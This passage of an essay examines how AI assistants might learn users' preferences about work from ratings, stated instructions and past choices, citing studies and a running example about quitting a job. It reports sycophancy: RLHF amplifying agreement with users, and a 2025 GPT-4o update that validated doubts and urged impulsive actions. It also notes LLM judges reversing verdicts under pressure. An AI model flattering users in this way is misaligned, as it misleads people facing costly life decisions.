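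Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot answers, scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the near-identical cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the figure was 36%, but some of those prompts differed in ways that should have changed the rating. For prompts that meant the same thing, scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. These last two percentages are rough because they come from only three pairs of prompts.

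Clear preferences seem to be more stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants repeat their comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the paper tested its reward models only on "much better" choices. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense. It suggests that ratings of advice about quitting may be inconsistent too, since two competent answers may both seem reasonable.

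In an experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people picked the better of two chatbot answers and then explained why. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One praised the answer they had just rejected as "specific and accurate".

The experiment suggests that people hold these preferences weakly, and that their explanations are a poor check on whether they meant them. It doesn't show that developers' data are wrong, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary training. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some sign of awareness.

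Unreliable picks are also hard to detect afterwards. Wu trained reward models on data with a known share of the picks reversed. In the smaller of two models, reversing 10% of the picks lowered accuracy, the usual measure of quality, by less than one percentage point, but reversing 16% halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers. In the larger model, reversing 33% halved that gap. Reversing the closest comparisons did far more damage than reversing the clear ones.

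Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' errors don't all cancel out, contrary to the common objection that inconsistencies are noise, which averages out over thousands of raters or which a better statistical model could absorb. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But the researchers haven't shown that removing these raters would produce a better chatbot, and they accept that many choices between a good answer and a bad one reflect real preferences.

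### A range of scores instead of one

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ turns the difference between the means, divided by the combined spread, into a probability. A wide spread is a sign that something missing from the data, such as who the rater is, affects how people judge the answer.

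The researchers tested the method on data in which some raters had looked for the more helpful answer and others for the less harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both sets scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A distributional model that scored each answer by the low end of its predicted range did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% compared with 68%.

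For the lottery winner, the bell-curve version can match all three results in the table almost exactly, but only if it gives "quit" the highest mean and by far the widest spread, and puts the other two answers close together with "cut hours" slightly ahead. A chatbot that went by the mean would then recommend quitting, while a cautious one that went by the bottom of the range would recommend shorter hours, and the ratings don't determine which rule it should use.

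Caution makes sense when a response might contain instructions for a weapon, but with careers it could steer everyone towards the advice that annoys the fewest raters. It might be better to treat the wide spread as a reason to ask the user what she dislikes about her job before recommending anything.

### When raters like to hear yes

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how training can increase it. If answers that agree with the user tend to score higher, training makes them more common, and pushing harder for a high score usually strengthens the effect. By the earlier arithmetic, if raters favour agreement 55% of the time, the chatbot could agree 88% of the time.

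Suppose a user writes that she has won $100,000 and will never need to work again. That prize would give someone in her forties only about $4,000 a year. If raters slightly prefer an answer with congratulations to one with this calculation, the chatbot may learn to congratulate people on decisions that would ruin them financially.

OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had been validating doubts, fuelling anger and "urging impulsive actions". Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which weakened its main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the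 model slightly "off", but OpenAI released it because users had rated it well.

Those ratings came from the people the chatbot was advising, so they avoid one weakness of paid raters' picks. But users gave them before they knew how the advice would turn out. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to resign may press the thumbs-up that evening and, a year later, regret resigning. OpenAI also said it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" (quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*).

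Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that penalises agreement just enough to stop training from increasing it. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief. That definition fits the $100,000 prize, but not a user who has plenty of money and says she longs to quit. She isn't mistaken about anything, and agreeing with her may respect her stated preference. But the same chatbot might agree just as readily next week, when she says she couldn't live without her job, and then she couldn't use its agreement to judge which remark to trust.

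### Written principles instead of picks

Developers can also write down what they want. In *constitutional AI*, they choose a list of principles, and a language model uses them to judge which of two answers is better. One principle might be to prefer the answer that helps users make their own decisions about work. Anyone can read and criticise a written principle, which is much harder to do with 100,000 picks by human raters.

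The principles still leave open whose views count. Coyne points out that they express the developers' preferences, while the model that applies them draws on the text it learned from. Its judgments about job advice may therefore reflect what people write about work, which could include far more complaints than reports of contentment. In one variant, a representative group of people chooses the principles. This gives the public some say over the rules, but a language model still applies them.

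Language models also have weaknesses as judges. Wu had fifteen of them compare answers and then pressed them to change their verdicts. Among the thirteen with clean results, the median model did so 91% of the time. Newer models may change their verdicts less often, since the ones Wu tested were well behind the best models of late 2026.

Lambert reported in September 2026 that the balance between human and AI picks in the latest models was not public. The leading companies still treat human picks as a competitive advantage, even though AI feedback is much cheaper. For mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically instead of using either, but no program can check whether someone was right to leave her job.

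Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate questions and deciding for each whose judgement should count. For advice about quitting, people who understand pensions could judge whether the sums are right, and a representative group could judge whether the tone is too pushy. Neither group would have to decide whether the woman who longs to stop working should resign, which the assistant would still have to learn from her.

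## Does a machine learn more from words, from choices or from both?

In the most direct test so far, an AI agent that had seen a person's choices predicted her later choices slightly better than an agent that had read her instructions. But the test used gambles, and measuring success by later choices favoured the agent that had seen choices. On social media, where systems have learned from behaviour for years, what people do can be a poor guide to what they say they want. A machine can learn from both words and choices, but its conclusions depend on how reliable each is assumed to be.

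### Thirteen gambles and a set of instructions

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran the test online with 267 American adults. Participants first made 13 choices, each between two gambles. While they could still see those choices, they wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose between gambles for them.

The researchers then set up two agents for each person, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. One received the 13 choices and the other the instructions. Participants next made 13 new choices between similar gambles, without knowing that the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions. A random draw decided whether a participant's bonus came from one of her own new choices or from an agent's, so she had a reason to write useful instructions.

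The agent given the choices predicted 74% of the new choices correctly, and the agent given the instructions predicted 71%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six.

Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the instructions. Two choices from the easy questions, in which one gamble was plainly better, raised accuracy only to 68%. This matters for employment records because someone who keeps a job she can't afford to lose has in effect answered an easy question, and her staying another twenty years would add little information about her preferences.

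The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. Ellis and Huang had Claude write instructions on each person's behalf, based on that person's first 13 choices. An agent that followed Claude's version got 73% right, about the same as the agent with the choices themselves. Claude's instructions were also more than six times as long as people's own. Text can therefore carry nearly all the useful information in the choices, at least when a capable writer produces it. (When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the instructions and made the predictions, accuracy was 71%, no better than with people's own.)

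Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. Suppose a person takes a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one. If both chances are then cut to a quarter, she has to choose between a 25% chance of the smaller prize and a 20% chance of the larger. Under expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, she should still choose the smaller prize, but many people switch. Each inconsistency of this kind lowered accuracy by about four points for the agent with the instructions and by less than three for the agent with the choices. Among people with no such inconsistencies, the two agents did about equally well.

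Participants were poor judges of which agent served them better. The agent given their choices did better for 46% of them, the agent given their instructions did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked people to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those without a tie picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. So an assistant can't safely rely on its user to say whether it should follow her instructions or her past choices.

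### A yardstick made of choices

Ellis and Huang counted a prediction as correct if it matched what the person later chose. Suppose someone misreads a certain kind of gamble in both rounds. The agent that has seen her first-round choices can learn to copy the mistake, and its prediction would count as correct. If she had noticed the problem and written "don't let me do that", the agent that followed her instructions would be marked wrong. Ellis and Huang suggest studying cases in which people's words and choices differ, for example because people give too much weight to the present, and note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such cases.

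Gambles also suit learning from choices unusually well. The researchers knew both options in every question, the participants could see the odds, and each person made 26 choices in under half an hour. People make few deliberate choices over a working life, and an assistant usually has to guess what the alternatives were. But preferences about work are probably also harder to put into words than preferences about gambles, which would make instructions less useful too.

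The survey by Abdel Haq and colleagues comes closer to careers. It asked Americans which of two life stories they would prefer for themselves. The stories differed in income, length of life, hardship at work and much else. When people saw the same pair again four weeks later, they chose the same life only 74% of the time. So even someone's past answer to the same question can fail to predict what she will say a month later.

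GPT-5.4 picked the same life as a given respondent about two-thirds of the time without knowing anything about that person. Its predictions did not meaningfully improve when Abdel Haq and colleagues told it each respondent's age, sex and family situation, along with their answers to eight questions about their attitudes to topics such as work, money and hardship. General statements about what matters in life may therefore be little help in predicting which life someone would pick. But the choices between stories were hypothetical, so they were stated preferences too, and a short questionnaire leaves out much that a conversation could bring up.

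### When behaviour is the worse guide

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model of social media around the example of a party guest who eats crisps until the bowl is empty. Her host could conclude that she loves crisps and refill the bowl, although she was hoping someone would take it away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each post is worth v on average to her reflective side and costs her W, the value of what she would otherwise be doing. After each post, there is a probability q that her reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability p that the post hooks her impulsive side, in which case she goes on to the next one without deciding to. If she opens the app at all, the averages for a visit are

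posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts she wants to read and the second covers those she reads because she can't stop. The table shows the results when v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Chance that a post hooks her (p) | Posts read | Benefit to her reflective side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
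| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.91 | 20 | 0 |

If p rises any further, her reflective side expects a loss and she stops opening the app. A platform that adjusted p to make her read as much as possible would therefore leave her with no benefit.

If the platform instead made its posts more interesting, raising q to 0.95 and keeping p at 0, she would again read 20 posts, but her benefit would be 20. The platform can't tell from the length of her visits which of these changes it has made.

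As with the crisps, someone who means to answer one work message after dinner may end up answering fifteen, and an assistant that counted the messages might infer that she likes working in the evening. The model fits these small decisions better than it fits staying in a job for twenty years, which hardly anyone does on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones, which is open to dispute.

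*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found an uneven gap between engagement on Twitter and what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users. One set was the ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, based on predictions of behaviour such as replying or lingering. The other was the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

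Twitter users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts in the chronological set. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, so their time favored the algorithm even though their ratings of political posts did not.

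The audit judged the algorithms against what people said, which favoured learning from words, just as the measure in the gambling experiment favoured learning from choices. Even so, the algorithm that learned from behaviour did slightly better overall. The audit therefore shows that behaviour can mislead about particular kinds of content, not that it is generally misleading.

Ranking posts by what users said also had a drawback. Milli and colleagues simulated a feed of the posts each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and less partisan content, but mostly because it dropped posts from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The simulation used only about twenty posts per user, half of which the algorithm had picked, so a feed with more posts to choose from might do better.

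Smaller studies have looked at what people choose when they design a feed deliberately. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When they put together a feed for an imaginary person, they picked more reliable sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed built for engagement. The researchers excluded people whose words and behaviour agreed, so the study can't show how common the gap is. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that when people ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, the order was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. This result doesn't show which feed people would be happier with after a month.

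### Putting both signals into one calculation

Ellis and Huang gave an agent both the instructions and the 13 choices. The two sources led to different predictions on about a quarter of the questions. On those questions, Claude's predictions matched the instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4's did so 49% of the time.

Each question had only two options, so one of the two predictions was right in every conflict. With Claude, the prediction from choices was three points more accurate overall, so it was right in roughly 56% of the conflicts. Claude was therefore leaning towards the slightly less accurate source. Ellis and Huang suggest that this reflects Anthropic's training, which gives priority to users' stated goals, but the two models differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, a user's choice of assistant may affect whether it acts on what she says or on what she has chosen in the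 past.

A learner can explicitly weigh words against choices by treating both as evidence about the same preference, each with its own error rate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a common way to do this, applying the noisy-choice formula to every kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) points out that researchers have rarely compared the kinds of feedback directly.

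Suppose the woman who longs to stop working prefers either leisure or work, and the learner starts by giving each equal probability. It assumes that 80% of people who prefer leisure would say "I would quit", as would 40% of people who prefer work, since people grumble about jobs they like. It also assumes that 60% of people who prefer leisure stay in work anyway, mostly because they need the money, compared with 95% of people who prefer work.

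| | She prefers leisure | She prefers work |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that she says "I would quit" | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability that she stays in work | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| All three multiplied | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probability that she prefers leisure is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.19), or 0.56. Her remark alone would have raised it from 0.5 to 0.67, but she stayed, which lowers it.

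Now suppose the learner's estimate is that only 10% of people who prefer leisure would stay in work. The product in the leisure column falls to 0.04, and the probability that she prefers leisure falls to 0.17. Only the estimate of how other people behave has changed, not anything she has said or done. Yet an assistant that would have leaned mildly towards helping her leave would now act as if she wants to stay.

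### How much should a learner trust each signal?

When a learner uses one kind of evidence, a wrong value for the reliability setting β may only rescale the inferred reward, but when it uses two, the error also affects which kind prevails when they conflict. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) simulated learners that set β wrongly for different kinds of feedback, and found that overestimating people's reliability did much more harm than underestimating it.

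A learner that underrates a person's reliability still favors the right conclusion when she chooses well, only with less confidence, but one that overrates it treats her mistakes as strong evidence of what she wants. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise assuming lower reliability when in doubt. In the example, using the 10% figure is riskier because it means assuming that nearly everyone who prefers leisure manages to act on that preference.

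They also found that a learner can estimate β from a small amount of feedback on tasks where it already knows the person's goal, but nobody has such tasks for careers. A more usable result is that when simulated people acted very unreliably, the learner learned more from asking them to compare two options than from watching them act. An assistant might likewise learn more by asking its user to compare two possible working weeks than by reading another year of her calendar.

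Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know her preference. If she says "I would quit" after each of ten bad Mondays, all ten remarks may be the same complaint about the Monday meeting. A learner that treats every repeated remark as new evidence makes the same mistake as one that counts each year of a permanent contract as a new decision.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, examine what happens when the assumptions behind one source are badly wrong. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A learner that treats both her words and her choices as almost completely reliable will rate every explanation as nearly impossible, and its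 conclusion may be worthless.

The same thing can happen with the woman's job. Suppose a learner assumes that among people who prefer leisure, 99% say they would quit and 1% stay, while among people who prefer work, 1% say they would quit and 99% stay. She says she would quit, and she stays. The learner then rates the two preferences as equally likely. If it had assumed that 3% of people who prefer leisure stay, instead of 1%, it would have put the probability that she prefers leisure at 75%. Its answer depends on the ratio of two small probabilities that nobody could estimate well. The low probability of her saying one thing and doing the other, only about 1% under either preference, is a better clue, because it suggests that at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong.

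Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that the learner should then become less certain, keep considering a range of compromises and avoid closing off options until it knows more. Suppose Alice asks for the shortest flight, but her past bookings suggest that she prefers the cheapest. An assistant should also consider the flights in between, and check with her before it books. An assistant this cautious does less, but it could still help the woman a good deal with her career. It could draw up a savings plan, which is useful whether or not she leaves, but should be more careful with a resignation letter, which is hard to take back.

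### Asking better questions

The assistant can ask a follow-up question instead of assuming an error rate. The figures of 60% and 10% differ mainly in how many people who prefer leisure are free to leave, so it could ask the woman whether she could afford to stop working. If she couldn't, she would probably have stayed whatever she preferred, so her record is almost no evidence of what she prefers. The probability that she prefers leisure then returns to about 0.67, the figure based on her remark alone. If she has been able to afford it for years, the 10% figure becomes more plausible, though habit or a sense of duty could still have kept her working.

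People also leave a lot out when they describe what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, call this the *articulation gap*. They asked 400 people to describe their ideal feed on the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and which qualities they would or wouldn't want in a post. Someone who wants a feed of light-hearted humour, for example, might not have thought about how much sarcasm to allow.

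After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one built from their first description, 29% preferred the old one, and the rest were neutral. Other participants received similar guidance but had to revise their descriptions alone, and their preferences split almost evenly. So the questions seem to have helped more than the chance to try again. The interview helped most when people's first descriptions left out what was particular to them, as a statement like "I long to stop working" does.

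Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, went further and had a language model suggest what people might mean. In one study, 21 participants judged whether a character in a simple farming game was behaving respectfully. The model guessed which features each person was relying on, suggested others and asked whether they mattered. It then used the conversation to predict the person's other judgements with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective questions. In a second study, nine participants decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would hurt someone, and reflection raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

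Blair and colleagues also trained simple neural networks on 30 judgements from each person, with no conversation. In the farming game, these networks reached only 59% and did worse than the reflective dialogue, which had used just four examples per person. In the driving dilemmas, they reached 79% and easily beat the dialogue. Conversation may therefore be most useful when examples are scarce and people mean different things by the same word, both of which are true of careers. The evidence is limited, since all 30 participants came from one university and none was making a decision about their own life.

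Several participants also revised their idea of respect during the dialogue, after the model suggested features they hadn't considered. That may be good if they ended up with a view they could better defend. But an assistant that asks a user whether she would miss her colleagues may make her miss them more, and a leading question could produce the preference it was supposed to detect.

The permitted answers also affect the result when a language model is answering. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 language models endorsed in general with the options they picked in specific dilemmas. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" as answers to the general questions made the two match better, and for one model the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing those answers in the dilemmas too lowered the correlation to around zero or below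 for many models, because they so often declined to pick a side. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) forced models to choose, as the lottery question does, and found that a minor change to the prompt could often reverse the choice.

### Trying it out

A woman can't learn what a year without work would be like by being asked about it, but she could find out by trying it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, on a much smaller scale. A platform can interrupt people with a suggested break, and if many of them then leave, impulse was probably keeping them there. A few months' leave interrupts a job in much the same way, because the person has to decide to go back.

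Suppose the woman takes six months off and has enough money to choose freely at the end. Suppose also that 80% of people who prefer leisure would then choose to stay off work, compared with 10% of people who prefer work. The table shows the probability that she prefers leisure, according to the two learners from the earlier example.

| | Learner that assumed 60% of leisure-lovers stay in work | Learner that assumed 10% |
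|---|---|---|
| Before the leave | 56% | 17% |
| She chooses to stay off | 91% | 63% |
| She chooses to go back | 22% | 4% |

Before the leave, the learners disagreed about which preference was more likely. Afterwards they agree whatever she chooses, though one is still more confident. They agree because her choice is much more likely under one preference than under the other, so their earlier assumptions matter less.

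The 80% and 10% are also assumptions that nobody has measured. Many employers would refuse six months' leave, and some people who took it would go back mainly because they had promised to. Six months may also be too short to get bored, so a woman who chose to stay off could still regret it in the third year.

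## Which signal should decide when they disagree?

Suppose the assistant knew for certain that the woman who longs to stop working will go back to her job after her leave. Suppose it also knew that she would stay off work if she fully understood both lives, and that without the job she would feel better on an average day but be less satisfied with her life as a whole. All of this could be true at once, and the assistant still wouldn't know whether to help her go back.

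What a system acting for her should follow is a normative question, separate from the factual question of what she wants. Kreitner, in *Anti-preferences*, distinguishes choices, preferences and welfare, so her choices may not match her preferences, and her preferences may not match her welfare. Better inference can narrow the gap between choices and preferences. Ellis and Huang, for example, tested whether words or past choices better predict later choices. But an accurate prediction doesn't show that the choice will be good for her, or that the assistant should pursue her good.

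### Follow what she chooses

The simplest policy is to follow her choices. She will live with the results, and she knows things about her life that her calendar doesn't show. In *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, Cholbi (2018) gives the usual reasons why governments try to satisfy people's desires, which are that doing so tends to make people happier and respects their autonomy. He argues, however, that the desire to work is an exception. An assistant that followed past choices would leave most people in their jobs, because most have stayed in them.

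However, people can choose things that don't appeal to them. Heathwood, in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes being disposed to try to get something from being genuinely attracted to it, and argues that the difference matters for wellbeing. A woman who gets up at six because her manager expects her at eight wants to go to work in the first, behavioural sense, but satisfying that desire may not make her any better off.

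A defender of choice can accept this. We often help friends do things we think they will regret, because the decision is theirs. But that only justifies carrying out decisions she has made. If the assistant turns away recruiters because she has stayed in her job for twenty years, it has made the decision itself.

### Follow what she would want if she knew more

Philosophers also discuss *ideal preferences*, which Li describes as the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems that would aim at these instead of at actual choices. Such a system could try to infer what a person would want after thinking harder.

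Most people would want some of this for themselves. Someone who resigns because she misread her pension statement won't be grateful that her assistant respected her choice. People also see a difference between what they would do and what they would like to do. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked people which of two options they would choose and which they would want themselves to choose. The answers differed in 28% of cases.

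This approach gives no general verdict on work. The assistant would correct mistakes about money, describe how other people fared after leaving their jobs, and perhaps suggest a trial. The approach is harder to apply when a person changes without learning anything new. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the paper's version, a man named Derek wants most of all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he did become a poet, he would dislike the life.

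Derek could be fully informed both before and after. Similarly, the woman might want to leave work knowing exactly what life without it is like, and want a job again two years later. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that when values drift like this, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so the assistant has no neutral way to pick between them.

Many mistakes about leaving work are more ordinary, such as never having asked about part-time hours, and correcting them helps even if harder conflicts remain. The greater danger is that nobody can check a guess about what she would want after ideal reflection, so an assistant could easily present its developers' opinions about work as her own deeper wishes.

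### Follow what makes her life go well

People usually hope their choices will make their lives better. When a choice is likely to make their lives worse, it seems perverse for an assistant to act on the choice instead of that hope.

But following wellbeing doesn't settle whether she should work, because momentary affect and life satisfaction support different answers. People feel worse at work than during almost anything else, which is a reason to leave. Unemployed people's daily mood is about average, but their life satisfaction is low, which is a reason to stay, at least for someone whom others expect to have a job. That reason is weaker for someone who can afford to leave and wants to, since most willing retirees are content. More data on either measure won't show how much weight to give daily mood relative to life satisfaction.

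Perhaps people's own choices could supply the weights. Benjamin and colleagues tested how closely choices follow expected wellbeing by surveying patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University, 2,699 people in all. In one question, people said whether they would choose a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep or one paying $140,000 that allowed about six. They also said which job would make them happier or, in one version, more satisfied with life.

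On average, the two answers matched 83% of the time. The table shows some of the results. The student figures exclude people who expected to be equally happy either way.

| Choice | Who answered | Chose the option they expected to make them happier | Chose pay or career, though they expected the other to make them happier | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sleep or more pay | Denver patients | 87% | 12% | 1% |
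| More sleep or more pay | American adults | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| More sleep or more pay | Students | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Being near friends or more pay | Denver patients | 84% | 14% | 2% |
| Following an interest or a practical career | Students | 62% | 35% | 3% |

Of the students who expected to be happier following their interest, more than half would still have chosen the practical career. Whenever one option offered more money, people favoured it more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. An assistant that maximised expected happiness would therefore steer people towards lower-paid jobs than they would choose for themselves.

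Only 7% of the students said that any of these mismatches was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of what they chose, but a sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also mattered. UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that scientists who call such choices mistakes have misinterpreted what people want.

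The choices were hypothetical, and asking the same person both questions may have drawn attention to the contrast. When different people answered the two questions, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points.

In *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (Benjamin, 2014), the same economists studied a real decision: how American medical students rank the hospital training programmes they would like to join. The matching system gives students good reason to rank honestly. Shortly after the deadline for submitting rankings, 561 students also rated their top four programmes in several ways, including on a ladder from the worst possible life to the best.

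| Measure | Preferred programme rated higher | Rated the same | Rated lower | Matches, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | 65% | 18% | 17% | 80% |
| Life satisfaction | 59% | 23% | 18% | 77% |
| Happiness | 52% | 27% | 21% | 71% |

A programme's prestige and whether it suited their partner mattered more to the students' choices than to their wellbeing ratings, and their social life mattered less. They had deliberated for months with plenty of advice, so haste probably doesn't explain the difference. A doctor who takes a duller post so that her husband can keep his job hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Some psychologists do treat such mismatches as mistakes, because they think people give too much weight to things like pay and too little to how they will feel, and the students might have agreed with them ten years later.

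Life satisfaction matched choice more closely than happiness did in both studies. Among the Denver patients, it disagreed with choice 11% of the time, compared with 17% for happiness. This is a reason to prefer life satisfaction as a guide if we already think people's choices deserve respect. It doesn't help if we want to use wellbeing to correct those choices, because we would be relying on the same choices to pick the measure.

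### Follow the standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences should not be the target at all. They treat preferences as evidence, and propose that a system should follow standards suited to its social role. For example, a tutor who did whatever a pupil preferred would be a bad tutor. They say chatbot training already works this way, since raters mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful.

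They suggest that a good general-purpose assistant doesn't assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another. So it wouldn't treat a complaint about Mondays as a wish to resign. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed decision and stays agnostic about which is better. It gives the person's values priority over her passing requests, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also considers other people, so it might urge a nurse not to walk out in the middle of a shift.

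Such an assistant has no view on whether the woman should work. It would check her calculations, ask what she would miss, and leave the decision to her. People who disagree about work could probably agree on most of this, since they want an adviser to mention the lost pension whether they love or hate their jobs.

The company that writes the standards has its own interests. If it sells its assistant mainly to employers, it may be tempted to decide that good assistants encourage people to stay in their jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards, and they accept that society hasn't yet settled what a good assistant is. Negotiation would limit the company's power, but it could also write common prejudices into the standards, including contempt for people without jobs. A standard like "respect her values" is also little help when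 she values both her freedom and her profession.

### Keep her options open

An assistant that doesn't know which of these views is right could avoid doing anything hard to undo, and defer to her on the rest. This would limit the harm from a mistake. A nurse who takes a year's unpaid leave and hates it can return to her ward, but if she resigns and lets her licence lapse, she may have to retrain. This approach favours trying shorter hours before leave and leave before resignation, and keeping up any qualifications she might need again.

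Caution tends to favour whatever someone is already doing, which for most adults means having a job. But staying in a job also closes off options. If a woman of 45 postpones leaving for five years, her parents may no longer be well enough to travel with her. A careful assistant would consider what she could lose by waiting and agree a date with her for the decision, so that she doesn't keep putting it off until she retires.

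Deferring to her also doesn't cover the small decisions she wants an agent to make without asking, such as how warmly to answer a recruiter. For those, the agent still has to decide which signal to follow.

### What if she wants to work because idleness is shameful?

Unemployment hurts less when others don't expect a person to have a job, so the woman may keep working partly because she would be ashamed to be unemployed. If so, it isn't obvious that an assistant should serve her attachment to work.

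Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person has adjusted it to their limited options. The usual example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Cholbi sees nothing wrong with giving up on grapes that are out of reach, but considers it a mistake to think worse of them.

Cholbi argues that the desire to work is adaptive in a troubling way, and that policymakers should give it less weight than other desires. He says people form it in unjust conditions, because nearly everyone has to work, often for poor pay and under employers who restrict their freedom. One sign he points to that the injustice has shaped the desire is *unthinkability*, where people know others live without work but don't see it as a real option for themselves. Another is *underdetermination*, where people's overall judgement of work doesn't follow from their judgements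 of its parts. He cites a 2008 study of American workers in which 51% were satisfied with their jobs as a whole, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six aspects.

Those figures are weak evidence. Being "very satisfied" with one aspect of a job is a stricter test than being satisfied overall. The six aspects were hours, training, health benefits, pensions, retirement age and income. They leave out colleagues, status and purpose, which may be what people like about their jobs. Unthinkability also fits poorly with the survey by Jacobs, in which most workers were willing to leave their jobs for a guaranteed income.

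But the worry about shame doesn't depend on those figures. If assistants help millions of people stay in work out of shame, they also help preserve the expectation that causes it. On this view, helping people act on their attachment to work harms anyone who would otherwise be free to live differently, perhaps including the woman herself.

The attachment to work may instead reflect something people need. The LSE blog post attributes the desire to keep working partly to a need to be productive and creative. Politicians often go further. *Beyond the work-centred society* (Lewis, 2018) quotes a British MP who thought that people who lose their work lose the meaning and purpose of their lives, and criticises this view of paid labour as uncritical.

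A preference can also be worth satisfying even if a person formed it in bad conditions. The Rohingya refugees who gained more from paid work than from cash had very few options, and discounting their wish to work wouldn't have given them more options. The objection also applies to the wish not to work. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how power relations shape what people want from work and care. A woman who says she would rather be at home may have adapted to employers who never promoted her.

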